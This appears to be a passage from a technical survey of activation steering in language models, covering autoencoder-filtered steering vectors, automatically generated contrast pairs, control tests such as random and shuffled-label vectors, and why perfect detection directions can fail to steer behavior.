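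Of the 131,072 features, they kept the 1,000 to 10,000 whose average activity differed most between the two sides, set the rest to zero and rebuilt each activation. They also added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, then computed the difference of means as usual.

The table shows how much steering raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's replies with the intended behavior, in percentage points. The researchers tried four settings for the number of features:

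| Behavior | Plain difference of means | Filtered, best setting | Filtered, average of four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 38 | 46 | 40.5 |
| Refusal | 34 | 32 | 29 |
| Sycophancy | 16 | 26 | 22.5 |
| Accepting shutdown | 14 | 22 | 19 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Accepting correction | 14 | 18 | 13.5 |

The best setting beats the plain vector for every behavior except refusal. But each behavior had 50 test prompts, so a single reply changes the score by 2 points, and choosing the best of four settings on those same prompts favors the filtered vectors. The average gain across all settings and behaviors is only about 2 points.

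This filter also targets random noise, not confounds. If the refusing answer were always "A", the features for "A" would differ strongly between the two sides, so the filter would keep them.

*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) describes a method that could remove such a confound. The method uses written explanations of the autoencoder's features to decide which are spurious, subtracts those, and adds related features that the training texts missed. The result depends on the explanations and on how the autoencoder divides the activations. When Hiramatsu and colleagues repeated their analysis of safety data with another random seed, they found the same general topics but a different number of parts, some broader and some narrower. If one feature responds to both violent wording and harmful intent, the researcher can't remove one without the other.

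### Generating the contrasts automatically

Software can also write contrast pairs that share most of their content from the start. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang and colleagues do this with the lists of clues described earlier, in four steps:

1. They search a dictionary database for words related to the target, such as "treasury" for "bank". GPT-4o keeps those that a guesser might confuse with the target.
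2. GPT-4o writes the pairs of lists, each with two or three shared clues plus four or five that fit only one of the words.
3. Besides the length filter, others remove clues that give away the answer, near-duplicates and pairs that fail GPT-4o's checks. They also drop lists that a classifier can't tell apart from the model's activations.
4. They average the activation differences over the remaining pairs.

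For refusal, the researchers chose the opposing words themselves (comply, explain and roleplay) and averaged the three resulting vectors. They built a vector for honesty in the same way. A language model rated how clearly each of Llama 3.1 8B's replies showed the target behavior, from 0 to 2. On unrelated prompts, such as a request for a resignation letter, a high score is bad:

| Vector | Refusal: harmful requests | Refusal: unrelated prompts | Honesty: misleading claims | Honesty: unrelated prompts |
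|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Clue lists | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

The clue-list vectors had more of the intended effect and fewer side effects. Stronger steering alone probably doesn't explain this, since it would normally increase both. But the unrelated prompts didn't include harmless requests that sound harmful, so the test doesn't show whether the refusal vector also encodes alarming wording. The classifier filter could even select for a confound, because any consistent difference between two lists makes them easier to tell apart. Wang and colleagues describe the behavior results as preliminary.

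Researchers can also reweight the texts they already have. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, estimate how much each example contributes to a model's tendency to write about a concept, and give the most influential examples more weight. In tests on toxicity, truthfulness and mentions of particular objects, this steered better than comparable methods that weight all examples equally. Reweighting wouldn't remove a confound that the most influential examples share.

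### Tests that a vector should pass

Each of these tests can expose a different kind of mistake:

| Test | What the researcher does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-only classifier | Tries to separate the two sets using only words, length and punctuation | It works |
| Random and shuffled-label vectors | Steers with vectors of the same length that shouldn't encode the property | They have a similar effect |
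| Held-out formats | Changes the answer letters, template or type of question | The effect disappears or follows the old format |
| Off-target behaviors | Steers on tasks that the model already handles well | Performance falls |
| Opposing predictions | Uses a task where the intended property and the likeliest confound call for different outputs | The output fits the confound |

A researcher can run the first test before building the vector because it doesn't require steering. Bosco and Srinivasan's surface-matched prompts passed it. A high score would show which words or formats to balance, but it wouldn't prove that the vector encodes wording.

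#### Random and shuffled-label vectors

Comparing a steering vector with random vectors of the same size shows whether its effect depends on its direction. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) made this comparison with models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In several conditions, the chosen vector's score wasn't clearly different from those of 20 random vectors.

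To make a shuffled-label vector, a researcher assigns the same texts to the two sides at random and repeats the calculation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that this vector tests whether the procedure produces the effect even without the real labels. A random vector with the same covariance as the activations tests whether any typical direction would produce the effect.

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos tried to repair a small Llama model that labeled every logical contradiction as an entailment. Their steering vector corrected 100% of the errors, but so did a shuffled one. Random vectors had no effect, so using them as the only control would have made the real vector look specific.

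The researchers blame the label confound described earlier. But shuffling should balance the labels on average, so chance probably played a part. In any one shuffle, one side gets slightly more contradictions, and the resulting small difference points mostly along the direction in which the texts vary most, which here is the answer label. Scaling the vector to length 1 then turns this small difference into a full-strength steering vector. Comparing the real vector with vectors from many shuffles, before any rescaling, would avoid this problem.

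#### Changed formats and tasks the model can already do

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector encodes an answer's meaning or its letter. They used questions about whether a behavior was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. When building the vectors, they always used A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then changed which letter stood for which answer without changing the vectors.

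With the original letters, steering raised the target answer's score relative to the other answer by 4.63 on a logarithmic scale. When the letters were reassigned so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, steering still favored the old target letter by 3.00, while the score for the intended meaning fell by 0.33. The letter effect was larger than the meaning effect under all five new arrangements. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect, so a confound can be a small part of a vector and still control the output. On another dataset about social norms, the vectors mostly followed meaning, so each vector needs its own test.

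Tests on off-target tasks revealed the problem with Yuan and Vlachos's vector. When they added it to the model on problems the model already solved with 99.6% accuracy, accuracy fell to 40.4%. The model wrongly answered "contradiction" on 298 of 500 problems. Directly raising the score of that word corrected the original errors just as well as the vector did. A researcher could run a similar comparison for a refusal vector. If raising the probability of "Sorry" has the same effects, the vector may encode little beyond the word.

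#### Rival vectors

Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task uses opposing predictions to distinguish harm from refusal. Xu and Sun (2026) offer a more general version in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They built one vector for Kantian ethics and another for utilitarianism by contrasting an instruction to use each framework with a neutral one. They then scored every reply from 0 to 1 on each framework.

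Written instructions raised the requested framework's score and lowered its rival's. The vectors moved the two scores similarly, and some pairs produced identical replies. None of the main configurations separated the frameworks by 1/12 of a point, the researchers' minimum useful difference, while the written instructions separated them by at least 0.75.

Both instructions ask for some ethical framework and the neutral instruction doesn't, so this shared request dominates both vectors. Only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length distinguished it from the other, equivalent to a cosine of 0.84 to 0.90 between them. Comparing them with random vectors couldn't reveal this, because random vectors don't contain the shared request. The same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so the test doesn't fail every vector.

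### Why good classification isn't enough

A direction can detect a property perfectly and still be useless for changing the model's behavior. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B with questions about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. A linear classifier distinguished the two with an AUROC of 1 from layer 5 onward, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

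The researchers built one detection direction from a difference of means and another from the model's output weights for cautious and confident opening words. Both separated real items from invented ones almost perfectly. Their cosines with a direction for declining to answer, also built from output weights, were only −0.06 and 0.12. Adding the difference of means made the model decline less often and invent more answers, but the second direction reduced invented answers to about 40%.

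The cosine of 0.12 may mostly reflect overlap between the word lists for the two output-weight directions. Both lists promote "I" and count against "The", but they treat "It" in opposite ways. If the weights for different words were perpendicular and equally long, these shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11. This overlap could also explain why the researchers found similar values, from 0.12 to 0.20, in four models. The failed steering is better evidence than the angle, and Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle doesn't predict whether a direction will steer.

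They then rotated the second detection direction 15 degrees towards the one for declining. On new questions, the model declined 73% of the obviously invented cases, up from 40%, and 60% of the subtler ones, up from 13%. It wrongly declined only one of 55 real questions. They didn't test the unrotated direction on these questions, but in a smaller test with 20 invented cases, it had done almost as well as the rotated one (85% compared with 90%), so the rotation may have added little.

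A detector only needs a direction along which the two groups have different values, and many directions may qualify, but a steering vector has to make the intended change to something that later layers use. Sparse autoencoders already separate these two jobs, using one set of weights to detect each feature and another to write it back. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also draws this distinction.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two jobs along a continuous range of directions:

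w ∝ (Σ_W + λ·I)⁻¹·v

Here v and Σ_W are the same as in the earlier classifier formula, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to a trained classifier's, while a very large λ gives v itself. To compare the directions fairly, the researchers adjusted each direction's strength until all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

In three models, the best detectors of truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The directions that steered best were closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means, though for sentiment the two steered about equally well. A researcher who chose between directions by AUROC alone would therefore have picked a much weaker steering vector for truthfulness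 in all three models.
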